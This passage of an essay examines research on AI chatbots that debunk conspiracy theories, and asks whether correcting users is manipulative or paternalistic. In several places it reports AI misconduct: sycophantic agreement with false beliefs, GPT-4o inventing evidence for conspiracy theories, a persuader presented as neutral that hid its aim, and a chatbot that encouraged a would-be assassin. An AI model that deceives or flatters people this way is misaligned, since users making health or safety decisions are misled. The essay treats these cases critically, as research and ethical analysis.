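In the first of the 2026 experiments, the standard dialogue reduced average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers labelled 50 "uncertain" and the next label up "probably true", so the average person started out thinking the theory was probably true, or slightly more likely than that, and ended up slightly less convinced. In the second experiment, average belief fell to 65.9.

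Some people changed their minds much more than this. Among those who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. Only 1.5% of the second experiment's control group fell below 50, so chance can't account for many of these cases. Still, more than three-quarters of the believers in each experiment stayed at 50 or above.

For the vaccine user, a smaller change could matter if it were enough to make her go to the clinic. Suppose again that going is worth 10 to her if the theory is false and −10 if it is true, and that staying at home is worth 0. She should go if her confidence in the theory is below 50, so an average fall from 80 to 66 or 69 would leave her at home on Thursday. But if she needs the treatment badly enough that going is worth 20 when the theory is false, she should go if her confidence is below about 67, and the fall to 66 would be just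 enough.

The effect also seems to vary between theories. When Costello and colleagues grouped people by topic, belief fell most for the Moon-landing hoax, by about 21 points, but rose by 5.6 points for theories about the harms of COVID vaccines.

The vaccine group had only 14 people, too few to distinguish a real rise from no change. The results for each topic are also simple before-and-after differences. When the researchers compared the second experiment's dialogue group with its control group, they found no significant variation in the effect between topics. In the original 2024 figures, belief in theories about the pandemic fell by nearly 12 points more in the dialogue group than in the control group. The Moon-landing result is easier to believe, because the theory makes claims that people can check and decades of rebuttals are available.

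All of these results depend on what people said about their own beliefs. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and given a lower rating to please them or to finish the survey. This is less plausible for the ratings two months later, which were still lower. Rabb and colleagues tested it more directly by telling some participants that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but giving them no counterarguments. These participants could tell what the researchers thought of the belief, yet a full dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the warning alone.

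The drops in belief are probably mostly real, but they may not change what people do. The experiments measured how likely people thought a theory was, and sometimes what they said they would do about it. They didn't test whether someone whose rating drops from 80 to 66 goes on to keep a vaccine appointment.

### Theories that are true or partly true

A chatbot instructed to argue against any conspiracy theory will sometimes argue against a true one. In the 2024 study, 1.2% of participants named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The dialogue didn't significantly lower their belief. The estimated effect was a rise of 6.5 points relative to the control group, but with so few people, the plausible range ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The dialogue did have a significantly different effect on true theories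 than on the others.

This fits the idea that people were responding to evidence, since the AI had less evidence against their theories when they were right. But the method isn't a reliable way to separate true theories from false ones, because Costello and colleagues found that an AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories when it argues for them.

Many theories are neither clearly true nor clearly false. For the 2026 experiments, the researchers used a separate AI with web search to judge how true each participant's theory was. In the first experiment, it rated about 70% of the theories false or mostly false, 19% mixed or partly true, and 7.5% plausible or mostly true. The rest were too vague to judge. In the second experiment, 10.4% of the theories were plausible. The AI that talked with participants was instructed to argue against every theory.

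The standard dialogue's effect was slightly larger for the plainly false theories. In the first experiment, belief in these fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all theories. These figures imply that belief in the other theories also fell, by very roughly 5 points. The same calculation gives about 11 points for the second experiment. Some of these reductions may have been justified, since a person can be too confident in a theory that is partly true. But neither experiment shows that the AI lowered people's confidence by the right amount.

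### Theories about recent events

An AI can draw on more than fifty years of other people's work to debunk the claim that the Moon landings were faked, but it has much less to go on if a theory is a week old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could reduce belief in such new theories after two shootings in the United States. In July 2024, within days of a gunman wounding Donald Trump at a rally, they recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attack. In September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk, they recruited another 1,042.

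After the Trump shooting and again after the Kirk shooting, half of the participants debated their own conspiracy theories with Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds. The rest either debated cats and dogs with the AI or read a fixed list of 15 checked facts about that shooting. Belief in people's own theories fell by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. It fell by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than in the group that read the facts.

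The list on its own therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point in each case. Its facts were accurate and sourced, but not tailored to individual participants. This is some of the best evidence that tailoring matters, though the dialogues also took longer and required more attention.

Since hardly anything was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI gave fewer facts and arguments than it does with older theories. It more often told people to be cautious while so much was unknown, asked them questions and pointed them to credible sources. With the Kirk shooting, it had more information and argued much as it would about an old theory. The effects were nearly the same size in both cases, so an AI can apparently make people less sure of a conspiracy theory even when it has few facts. Perhaps people also had less evidence for a theory they had only just formed.

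The dialogue raised trust in the official account of the Kirk shooting by about 5 points. It didn't raise trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, but there was hardly an official account at the time, so in this respect the participants' caution matched the state of the evidence.

A more serious problem was that the AI wrongly told people in 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing happened after its training ended. Leaving out these conversations made little difference to the immediate results, but anyone who noticed the error would have had good reason to stop listening. A chatbot that can't look up recent news may treat a real event as a rumour, and it could make the same mistake with a user who asks about a new vaccine theory.

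The dialogues may also make people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories, but the evidence is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who'd had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second attempt would be hidden from most people. But the Kirk dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. It seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to take the survey.

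### Theories tied to prejudice and politics

Conversations with AI can also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. In a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among those who talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in a control group that chatted about working from home. This is close to the effect on ordinary conspiracy theories, although one might expect antisemitic theories to be harder to shift because many are centuries old and bound up with people's feelings about Jews. The result also makes it less likely that the method works only with OpenAI's models.

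Overall, the conversations didn't make people view Jews more favourably. But among the 266 participants who initially viewed them unfavourably, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. The AI had mainly corrected factual claims, so some of the prejudice may have rested on those claims.

The effect on belief was less durable than in the 2024 study, though how much less depends on the measure. Among people who had the debunking dialogue, average belief ratings fell from 82.3 to 67.4, then rose to 70.3 about a month later, leaving 80% of the original fall. But the control group's ratings had also drifted down by then, which narrowed the gap between the groups. When the researchers used each person's immediate change to predict their change a month later, about half of the immediate change remained.

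A theory can also be tied to a political party, like the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two debunking AIs on 1,802 Republicans who believed in election fraud. One tailored its replies to the information behind a person's claim, and the other also tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both worked better than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. If facts are mainly what persuades people, tailoring arguments to their values may add little.

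### Questions instead of facts

An AI can also make people less sure of a theory without arguing against it. Street epistemologists talk to people about how they came to believe something and whether that is a reliable way to find the truth. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment with a chatbot that did roughly this. The chatbot asked people for the reasons behind a conspiracy belief, then discussed their reservations about it, without introducing facts of its own.

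Two other groups wrote instead of talking to a chatbot, one about their reasons for believing a theory and the other about their reservations. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. If anything, writing about reservations seemed to work best. So the AI may have been no more effective than a well-chosen question.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the finding that banning facts removed most of the effect. The instruction that banned facts also banned critical thinking, and the AI mostly told stories and appealed to people's feelings rather than helping them examine their own reasons. The street epistemology experiment also chose people with some doubt, who had rated their agreement at 6 to 9 out of 10, and then asked them about that doubt.

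Some of the fall may have been drift, since the researchers compared people with their own earlier ratings. *Just the Facts* also gives reason to doubt that explaining a belief weakens it much by itself. People who rated their theory before explaining their evidence averaged 82.5, and those who rated it afterwards averaged 80.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Asking people what doubts they have may be more useful than asking why they believe the theory.

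Another problem with reflection is that it can weaken any belief, true or false. When the researchers asked a fourth group to think about their reservations about ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, those beliefs weakened about as much as the conspiracy beliefs did. Questions suit a user who is more confident than her evidence justifies, but they don't tell her whether the evidence supports the theory. The vaccine user's decision depends on whether the theory is true, so a chatbot that only asked her questions would leave out something she needs to know.

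### People who wouldn't volunteer

Participants in these experiments were paid to complete a survey. They didn't sign up to have an AI argue with them, but most stayed once it began. The samples in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than Americans as a whole, and everyone used a computer because the researchers excluded people on phones. These differences may not matter much, since the effect didn't vary reliably with education, religion or party.

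Results for the most committed believers are mixed. In the 2026 experiments, people who said their theory was very important to their view of the world lowered their belief by 9.8 points more than the control group did. The effect for everyone else was 14.7 points, but the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. Hopkins and colleagues found the largest falls among the strongest election deniers. But Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect in the quarter of people with the strongest overall belief in antisemitic theories, and the street epistemologist experiment found no effect on those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

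A high rating for one theory therefore isn't evidence that someone can't be persuaded. Someone who distrusts nearly every official account may be harder to persuade, because she already suspects the source of each piece of evidence. The 2024 study found an effect even in people like this, so it's unclear how much harder they are to persuade. We also can't learn much from the results about people who organise around a theory or go to its events, since few of them are likely to take a paid survey.

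Some participants left when the AI started to argue. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the cats-and-dogs group, which was half the size, and none in the group that read the fact list. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged, so the dropouts didn't inflate the results. But participants were being paid, which gave them a reason to stay. Someone who isn't being paid can close the chat after one sentence, or open another chatbot and ask it to confirm the theory.

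Rabb and colleagues say that getting people to engage is a central challenge. They have set up a website, DebunkBot, where anyone can have such a conversation, and they suggest adding debunking chatbots to search engines and social media. They also warn that believers might see the chatbot as part of the plot. The vaccine user could easily do so, since she already thinks health officials and a drug company are working together.

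A user who asks an ordinary chatbot to confirm a theory has at least started a conversation, whereas many committed believers might never visit a debunking website. But participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss their theory, and none had told the AI to confirm it. The results show what evidence can do when someone is willing to read it, but not how many people who type "just confirm it" would keep reading a reply that disputes their theory.

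## Whether correcting the belief is manipulation

Suppose the vaccine user keeps reading, and her confidence in the theory drops from 80 to 66. She might complain that the chatbot manipulated her, because it tried to change her mind after she had asked it not to, had her exact reasons for believing the theory, and wrote faster than she could check. But her doctor also tries to change her mind, and few people would call that manipulation. Under most definitions, an open and honest correction isn't manipulation, though agreeing with her because she asked often is.

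### What manipulation is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people call manipulative, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration. Philosophers have struggled to find one definition that fits them all.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them, and the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, whereas a manipulated person finds out afterwards, if at all, and feels played. Lying is one way to manipulate, as when someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that their mother is coming to visit. The main objection to this definition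 is that nagging and guilt trips still seem manipulative, even though people usually notice them.

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulating someone means trying to lead them astray. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what they think is its ideal setting, as Iago does in *Othello*, largely with insinuations and red herrings. Someone who sincerely passes on a bad argument isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight isn't manipulation either.

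Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that many manipulators don't want to lead anyone astray. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will notice it wants them to eat well. If the students pick it for no good reason, that is only a side effect. Klenk looks at why the influencer chose the method. A persuader uses an argument because it shows the other person a reason, and would choose another method if it didn't, while a manipulator uses whatever works and doesn't care whether it shows a reason.

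On this kind of view, good arguments can be manipulative too. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a man who stands to inherit from his cousin. The cousin believes that life would not be worth living without God, so the man gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, hoping that he will kill himself. The cousin thinks the arguments over calmly, but the man has still manipulated him. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

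Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions instead of settling on one definition:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way earns the AI more reward in training.
- **Intent:** the AI acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will serve some goal, so the influence isn't a fluke.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her.
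- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

They think covertness is probably necessary, and that the other three are harder to build into a definition.

Most of these accounts refer to intentions, which a chatbot may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways around this problem, such as dropping the intention requirement or asking whether the designers took enough care. A chatbot's instructions and training can often stand in for its intentions. The debunking AI, for example, was told to persuade people, and a person with that aim would clearly be trying to change someone's mind. Noggle's account also requires the chatbot to have some view of what is true. GPT-4o seems to have something close to one, since it made far fewer false claims when researchers told it to be truthful. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated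 content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. If so, doubts about a chatbot's state of mind do little to excuse manipulative content.

### Agreement and correction compared

The table applies the definitions to a user who asks a chatbot to confirm a false theory. The chatbot has good reason to treat the theory as false, and the user doesn't know how readily the chatbot agrees with people.

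| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees because she asked | Yes, if it exploits her trust in its answer | Yes, if it is trying to make her believe something it takes to be false | Yes | Probably yes for the vaccine; little harm for the Moon |
| Corrects her openly with evidence | No | No | No, unless it would have used anything that worked | No, because she can see what it is doing |
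| Gives the same evidence while presented as neutral | Partly: its aim is hidden but its arguments aren't | Yes about itself, no about the theory | Yes, if the label is there to lower her guard | Partly covert, but probably harmless |
| Appeals to her emotions | Only if she can't tell | No, if the emotion fits the facts and bears on the question | No, if it does so to help her see a reason | Only if she can't tell, and then probably harmless |
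| Selects only the true facts that help its case against the theory | Yes, if she can't tell what is missing | Yes, if it omits facts it considers relevant | Yes, if it selects them only because they persuade | Covert, but perhaps harmless if the conclusion is true |

The definitions differ least over open correction. They differ more over agreeing on request, because a sycophantic chatbot may not be trying to mislead anyone. Its training rewarded it for pleasing people, and the user's false belief is a by-product, like the students' thoughtless choice of healthy food. Klenk's account fits this case best. It compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk with no regard for the truth. A chatbot that tells one user the vaccine is poison and the next that it is safe, because that is what each wants to hear, is doing something very similar. Carroll and colleagues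 add that training a chatbot on people's approval gives it an incentive to win that approval by any means.

On Klenk's account, even open correction might be manipulative, because an AI told to persuade might give good evidence only because it works. GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily when researchers told it to, and made up evidence for them. So the instruction to persuade is more suspect than the true statements the debunking AI made. A developer can remove most of this doubt by telling the AI to inform people instead. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, that instruction lowered belief about as much as the instruction to persuade.

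The user also said that she didn't want a debate. According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence but doesn't assent to it is being coerced, not manipulated. "Coerced" seems too strong a word for a user who can close the chat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a closer case, in which someone keeps offering good arguments to a person who has the right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want them. This looks like too much influence, but not like manipulation. It may be wrong for another reason, such as paternalism.

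#### Emotional appeals

Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative can depend on what question it is meant to settle. If the chatbot reminds the vaccine user how ill she could become without treatment, her fear fits the facts and is relevant to whether she should go to the clinic, but not to whether officials are hiding something. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues banned their AI from using facts, it often asked people to think about the victims of September 11. Sadness for the victims is fitting, but it isn't evidence about who planned the attacks. On Noggle's account, a chatbot uses a red herring when it knowingly appeals to a fitting emotion to settle an unrelated question.

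#### One-sided facts

Suppose the vaccine has a rare side effect that has nothing to do with a cover-up. A chatbot steering the user toward the right conclusion might leave it out because mentioning it could feed her theory. Its statements and the conclusion would all be true, but it would be paltering for her own good by withholding a fact she would have wanted to weigh. Noggle counts deliberate omission as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its donors' money goes on overheads, including large salaries.

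The way a chatbot words a fact can have the same effect. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to refuse a treatment. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses. A chatbot could avoid this by giving both figures.

The debunking experiments are open to the same criticism, because the AI argued against every theory, even the plausible ones. Arguing only one side does little harm when the theory is that NASA faked the Moon landing, since there is hardly any good evidence for it, but it could easily mislead someone whose theory is partly true.

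### The neutral label, tailoring and dense replies

Participants in the original 2024 experiments read that they would talk to a neutral AI, but it had instructions to talk them out of their theories. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface study, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. By that definition, the neutral label is a problem because it hid the AI's aim from participants.

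The best reply is that although the AI hid its aim, it made its arguments openly, and people could see that it disagreed with them once it began arguing. In their later experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. They overwhelmingly named the facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but an analysis of the AI's messages supports their answers. Belief fell further when the messages contained more evidence and cited more sources, while building rapport made almost no difference. If people can correctly name what changed their minds, the influence wasn't hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense.

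The AI also remained persuasive when the researchers told people that it would try to change their minds. This suggests that the concealment was unnecessary, but it doesn't excuse it. If a friend lies to you to borrow your car, he has still lied even if you would have lent it to him anyway. The result mainly makes it harder for a developer to argue that a chatbot has to hide its aim in order to help people. An ordinary chatbot doesn't need to make a formal announcement, because starting its reply with "I don't think that's true, and here's why" makes its aim clear.

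#### Using what the user disclosed

Users who explain why they believe a theory also show the chatbot how to change their minds. Susser and colleagues worry about technology that detects people's weak points. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt insecure, though the company said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at them.

Answering a person's reasons is different from exploiting her weaknesses. If the Moon-landing user says that the flag seems to wave, the chatbot can explain why. If the vaccine user mentions that her father died in hospital, the chatbot can address anything she infers from how he died. But if it brings him up later because she is easier to persuade when upset, it is exploiting her grief. She shared both her reasons and the fact of her father's death hoping for agreement, but anyone who gives a reason in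 conversation can expect a response to it.

The experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings suggest that answering people's own reasons for their beliefs helps, whereas tailoring arguments to people's values made no significant difference for theories about election fraud. This shows that an AI can change people's minds without exploiting their weaknesses, though it doesn't show that exploiting them wouldn't work.

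#### More claims than anyone can check

The standard dialogue in the first of the 2026 experiments averaged 1,226 words and about 26 factual claims. If it took as long as the conversations in 2024, participants read a new claim about every 19 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Noggle describes manipulators who flood someone with irrelevant information so that she can't concentrate on what matters. A chatbot that gives relevant facts in good faith isn't doing that, but the user may be no better able to check what it tells her.

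Such long replies don't seem necessary, since the AI worked at least as well when it was told to be brief. But even then it made about 18 claims per conversation, which is too many for most people to check. The bunking experiments also suggest that people don't reliably notice invented evidence. Nearly all of the AI's claims in the debunking experiments were true, but if they hadn't been, the participants might not have noticed.

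A user can check one or two strong points if each comes with a source she can open. If the chatbot gives her 26 claims, she mostly has to take its word for them. That is a weaker way of giving her reasons, but it isn't necessarily manipulation, since people often take experts' word for things.

### Consent to being agreed with

An obvious defence of a chatbot that confirms a conspiracy theory is that the user asked it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it isn't being manipulated. For example, a person could ask a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. "Just confirm it" may seem like a similar request.

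But what the user has consented to depends on what she thinks a yes means. The chatbot hasn't deceived her if she knows that it agrees with everyone and wants to hear a yes anyway. If she thinks it would have told her had she been wrong, she hasn't received the independent confirmation she consented to.

Many users probably expect some flattery but don't know how much. A general warning wouldn't tell them, but the chatbot could say, "I can say that, but I'd say it about any theory you gave me, so it isn't evidence." A user who still wants the chatbot to agree after reading that has given real consent. Many would probably lose interest, because they wanted to know that they were right.

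Even informed consent may not cover every effect of the chatbot's answer. A user might sensibly ignore its yes but believe the reasons it gives, unless she also knows that it chose them to suit her. The Claude users who came to suspect ever larger plots hadn't agreed to that when they first asked for reassurance.

Noggle also points out that people can know that someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions and still give in. So a lonely user who knows that the chatbot flatters everyone may still be easy to manipulate, even if they are hard to deceive.

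### Why harm can't be the only test

We can't tell whether a chatbot manipulated a user just from whether it left her better or worse off. Suppose one chatbot tells the vaccine user that it has no view, then steers her to the clinic with carefully selected facts, and the treatment works. Another tells her, "I agree with everyone who asks, so don't rely on this, but yes, there's a cover-up." She ignores the warning, stays at home and gets sicker. If manipulation just meant influence that harms someone's interests, only the second chatbot would have manipulated her, even though it was open about what it was doing and the first one tricked her.

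The second chatbot may still have behaved worse. It said something false to someone about to make a medical decision, and a warning doesn't excuse that. But it did wrong by endangering her health, not by influencing her covertly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

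Harm is also difficult to define. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The vaccine user, whose confidence was at 80, was already going to stay at home. If the chatbot's yes raises her confidence to 90, she still stays at home, so by this definition it hasn't damaged her health. The same yes could seriously harm someone who was at 45 and still deciding. A test based only on health therefore treats the same dishonest answer differently depending on how confident the user already was.

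It makes more sense to ask separately whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is justified. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation damages a person's autonomy, but that a greater benefit can sometimes justify it. Many people would accept hiding the chatbot's aim if that were the only way to get the vaccine user to a treatment that would save her life. The case for hiding it is much weaker if open correction works about as well, as the experiments suggest.

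### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. For the main ban to apply, all of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
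3. This causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

Confirming the Moon-landing theory almost certainly isn't illegal under Article 5, because it leads to no harmful decision. The vaccine version comes closer, because missing the treatment could do significant harm and telling someone that a false theory is true could count as deceptive. Whether the chatbot does this "purposefully" is less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the law was still a draft, proposes using intent to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents. A chatbot that has learned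 to agree with users to win their approval does so systematically. But a company could reply that it never meant the chatbot to deceive anyone, and that the user asked for the answer. The ban covers distorting effects as well as objectives, which weakens that defence, but the deception must still be purposeful.

A bigger obstacle in this case is that the user was going to stay at home anyway. The ban would fit an undecided user better. If she would go to the clinic whenever her confidence in the theory was below 50, a chatbot that raised it from 45 to 58 would change her decision. The bunking AIs raised belief by about that much, though a simple yes might have less effect.

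Mirroring a user's beliefs over a long period could do more damage and be harder to prosecute. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned part of what people typed into its replies. Its creator was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. Krook is mainly concerned about therapeutic chatbots that reinforce a user's distress over weeks or months. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this harm because the individual conversations seem insignificant. The same would be true of a chatbot that agreed with a slightly larger conspiracy theory each week, since it would be hard to show which reply changed the user's decision.

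Krook describes a case in which a chatbot reassured a British man that he wasn't mad for being an "assassin" and that he would succeed in killing the Queen. The potential harm was significant, and Article 5 counts harm to other people. A prosecutor would still have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique and that the man wouldn't have made the same decision without it.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't solve the problem. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even deepen people's trust. The vaccine user already knows she is talking to an AI, but she doesn't know that it would have agreed with the opposite theory.

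Article 5 doesn't prohibit correcting her openly. It probably doesn't prohibit correcting her covertly either, if the vaccine is good for her, because the ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. But if the chatbot were wrong about the vaccine and used deception to get her to the clinic, the ban could apply.

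## Whether correcting the belief is paternalistic

An open correction may be paternalistic even if it isn't manipulative. The user told the chatbot that she didn't want a debate, and it gave her one on the grounds that a truer belief would be better for her. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and epistemic paternalism is interfering with her inquiry or beliefs for the same reason. It isn't obvious that a chatbot interferes with either by writing a reply that she can scroll past.

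### The three conditions

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1991) introduced the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism*, using the example of a judge who keeps some evidence from a jury. A defendant's past crimes may be relevant, but the judge fears that jurors would make too much of them and reach the wrong verdict. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in a book of the same name, gives three conditions that a practice must meet to be epistemically paternalistic:

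1. It interferes with people's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
2. It does so without consulting them about whether to interfere.
3. Its purpose, or one of its purposes, is to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them truer beliefs.

The judge interferes by hiding evidence, while a chatbot that corrects the user adds evidence. But Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* counts unwanted disclosure as interference, as well as withholding information, deception and coercion. A doctor who tells a patient the result of a genetic test she asked not to hear interferes with her inquiry, even though the result is true. Aird also reads the first condition broadly, so that deleting a Facebook page that blames COVID on 5G masts interferes with people who want to inquire using everything anyone has written, including the false parts.

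If the condition is too broad, though, almost any conversation meets it. A user might choose to inquire by getting every chatbot she can find to confirm her belief. The first one to disagree would spoil her plan, but it wouldn't make her less free, because freedom to inquire covers what she reads and whom she asks, not what they answer. It makes more sense to say that a chatbot interferes when it takes information away from her or makes information hard for her to avoid. By that standard, one sentence of disagreement interferes much less than ten paragraphs.

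Taken literally, the second condition has a loophole. A chatbot could ask a user, "May I show you some evidence?" and show it to her even after she says no. It would still have consulted her. Bullock closes the loophole by saying that paternalism involves failing to treat someone as an authority on whether anyone should interfere with her.

Whether the third condition is met depends on why the developer wants its chatbot to correct people. A company that only wants to avoid bad press about vaccines isn't being paternalistic. If it wants users both to believe the truth and to get treatment, Bullock would call this mixed epistemic paternalism. The vaccine correction is probably mixed, while the Moon-landing correction is closer to pure epistemic paternalism, since better beliefs are nearly all the user could gain from it.

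### Five cases, from an answer to a campaign

The table applies the conditions to five things an AI might do, starting with the least intrusive.

| What the AI does | Does it interfere with her inquiry? | Does it go ahead without her say? | Does it aim to improve her beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully answers "Did NASA stage the landing?" | No | No, she asked | Often |
| Declines to say that the theory is true | Hardly, since she only goes without a yes | Yes | Not if it is only being honest |
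| Corrects something she mentioned in passing | Slightly, if she would rather not hear it | Yes | Yes |
| Goes on arguing after she says stop | Yes, until she leaves | Yes, against her stated wish | Yes |
| Seeks out believers and sends them targeted messages | Yes, if they can't easily avoid them | Yes | Yes, unless the sender has some other purpose |

Only the last two cases clearly meet all three conditions. The third is borderline. Suppose a user wants help with a quiz about space and claims that the Moon landing was fake. If the chatbot says in one sentence that it was real and then writes the quiz, it has technically been a little paternalistic, but no more than most people are in everyday conversation.

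In her original message, "I don't need a debate. Just confirm it", she asks the chatbot in advance not to argue. If it declines to confirm the belief and gives its main reason in a sentence or two, its reply is close to the second case, while a long rebuttal is closer to the fourth.

The debunking experiments included real examples of the fourth case. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which one participant wrote "I can't argue with a computer" and another told the AI to "take a hike". The AI had no instruction to stop if people objected. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have strengthened these people's beliefs, though a few angry messages can't show that they did. The interference is milder for an ordinary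 user, who can leave without losing a payment.

In the fifth case, people haven't started a conversation. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) imagines an honest politician who campaigns online using only sound arguments. He works out which arguments will persuade each voter and shows her only those. Voters assume he has told them whatever matters most, so he misleads them about what he stands for without saying anything false. A health agency could do the same by having an AI find people who doubt a vaccine and send each person only the argument likely to persuade them. Advertising a debunking website where anyone can start a conversation is much less intrusive, because people can decide whether to click.

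Aird (2025) warns in *Fighting falsity* that a poor objection to a false claim may also make bystanders who knew the truth unsure of it. This risk arises in a public forum but not in a private chat, which has no bystanders.

### Arguments for correcting her

When a chatbot gives a user reasons, she is free to reject them. She can check the evidence, argue back or close the window, whereas jurors can't weigh evidence they never see. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, when the speaker does it out of distrust in her judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to decide. *Paternalism at a Distance* discusses Jonathan Quong's similar view that paternalism, which typically rests on a judgment that a person can't effectively pursue her own interests, is wrong because it denies her status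 as a free and equal citizen.

Bondy (2024) defends rational persuasion against Tsai, but Tsai's point is a good guide to how a chatbot should write. Explaining the Moon landing as though to a child insults the user even if every fact is right. Still, disagreement doesn't have to express distrust. Telling the user about the rod in the flag treats her as someone who can follow an argument and might change her mind, which is more respectful than saying yes because a no might upset her.

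A chatbot can also decline to call the theory true without any paternalistic motive. If a friend won't sign a false statement for you, he is protecting his own honesty, not trying to improve your beliefs. But honesty only requires the chatbot not to say false things. If it goes on to argue against the theory, for example by discussing photographs of the Moon, the justification has to involve the user.

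One such reason is that most people who believe a theory want to be right about it, so a correction may serve the user's own wishes. But wanting to be right isn't consent to every correction. The chatbot can ask the user whether she would want to know if she were wrong. If she says yes, the second condition isn't met and the correction isn't paternalistic.

The last argument is that correcting the user may protect other people. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill said that the only good reason for forcing someone to do something is to prevent harm to others. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that this combines two principles. One allows interference to protect other people, which hardly anyone disputes. The other says that a person's own good is never enough to justify compulsion. If the vaccine protects against a contagious disease, or the user is deciding for her child, the chatbot has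 a reason to correct her that isn't paternalistic. But almost any belief could harm somebody, so the chatbot needs to identify a specific risk, and it has none in the Moon-landing version. If its developer mainly wants to improve people's beliefs, mentioning other people's safety doesn't change that motive.

### Soft and hard paternalism

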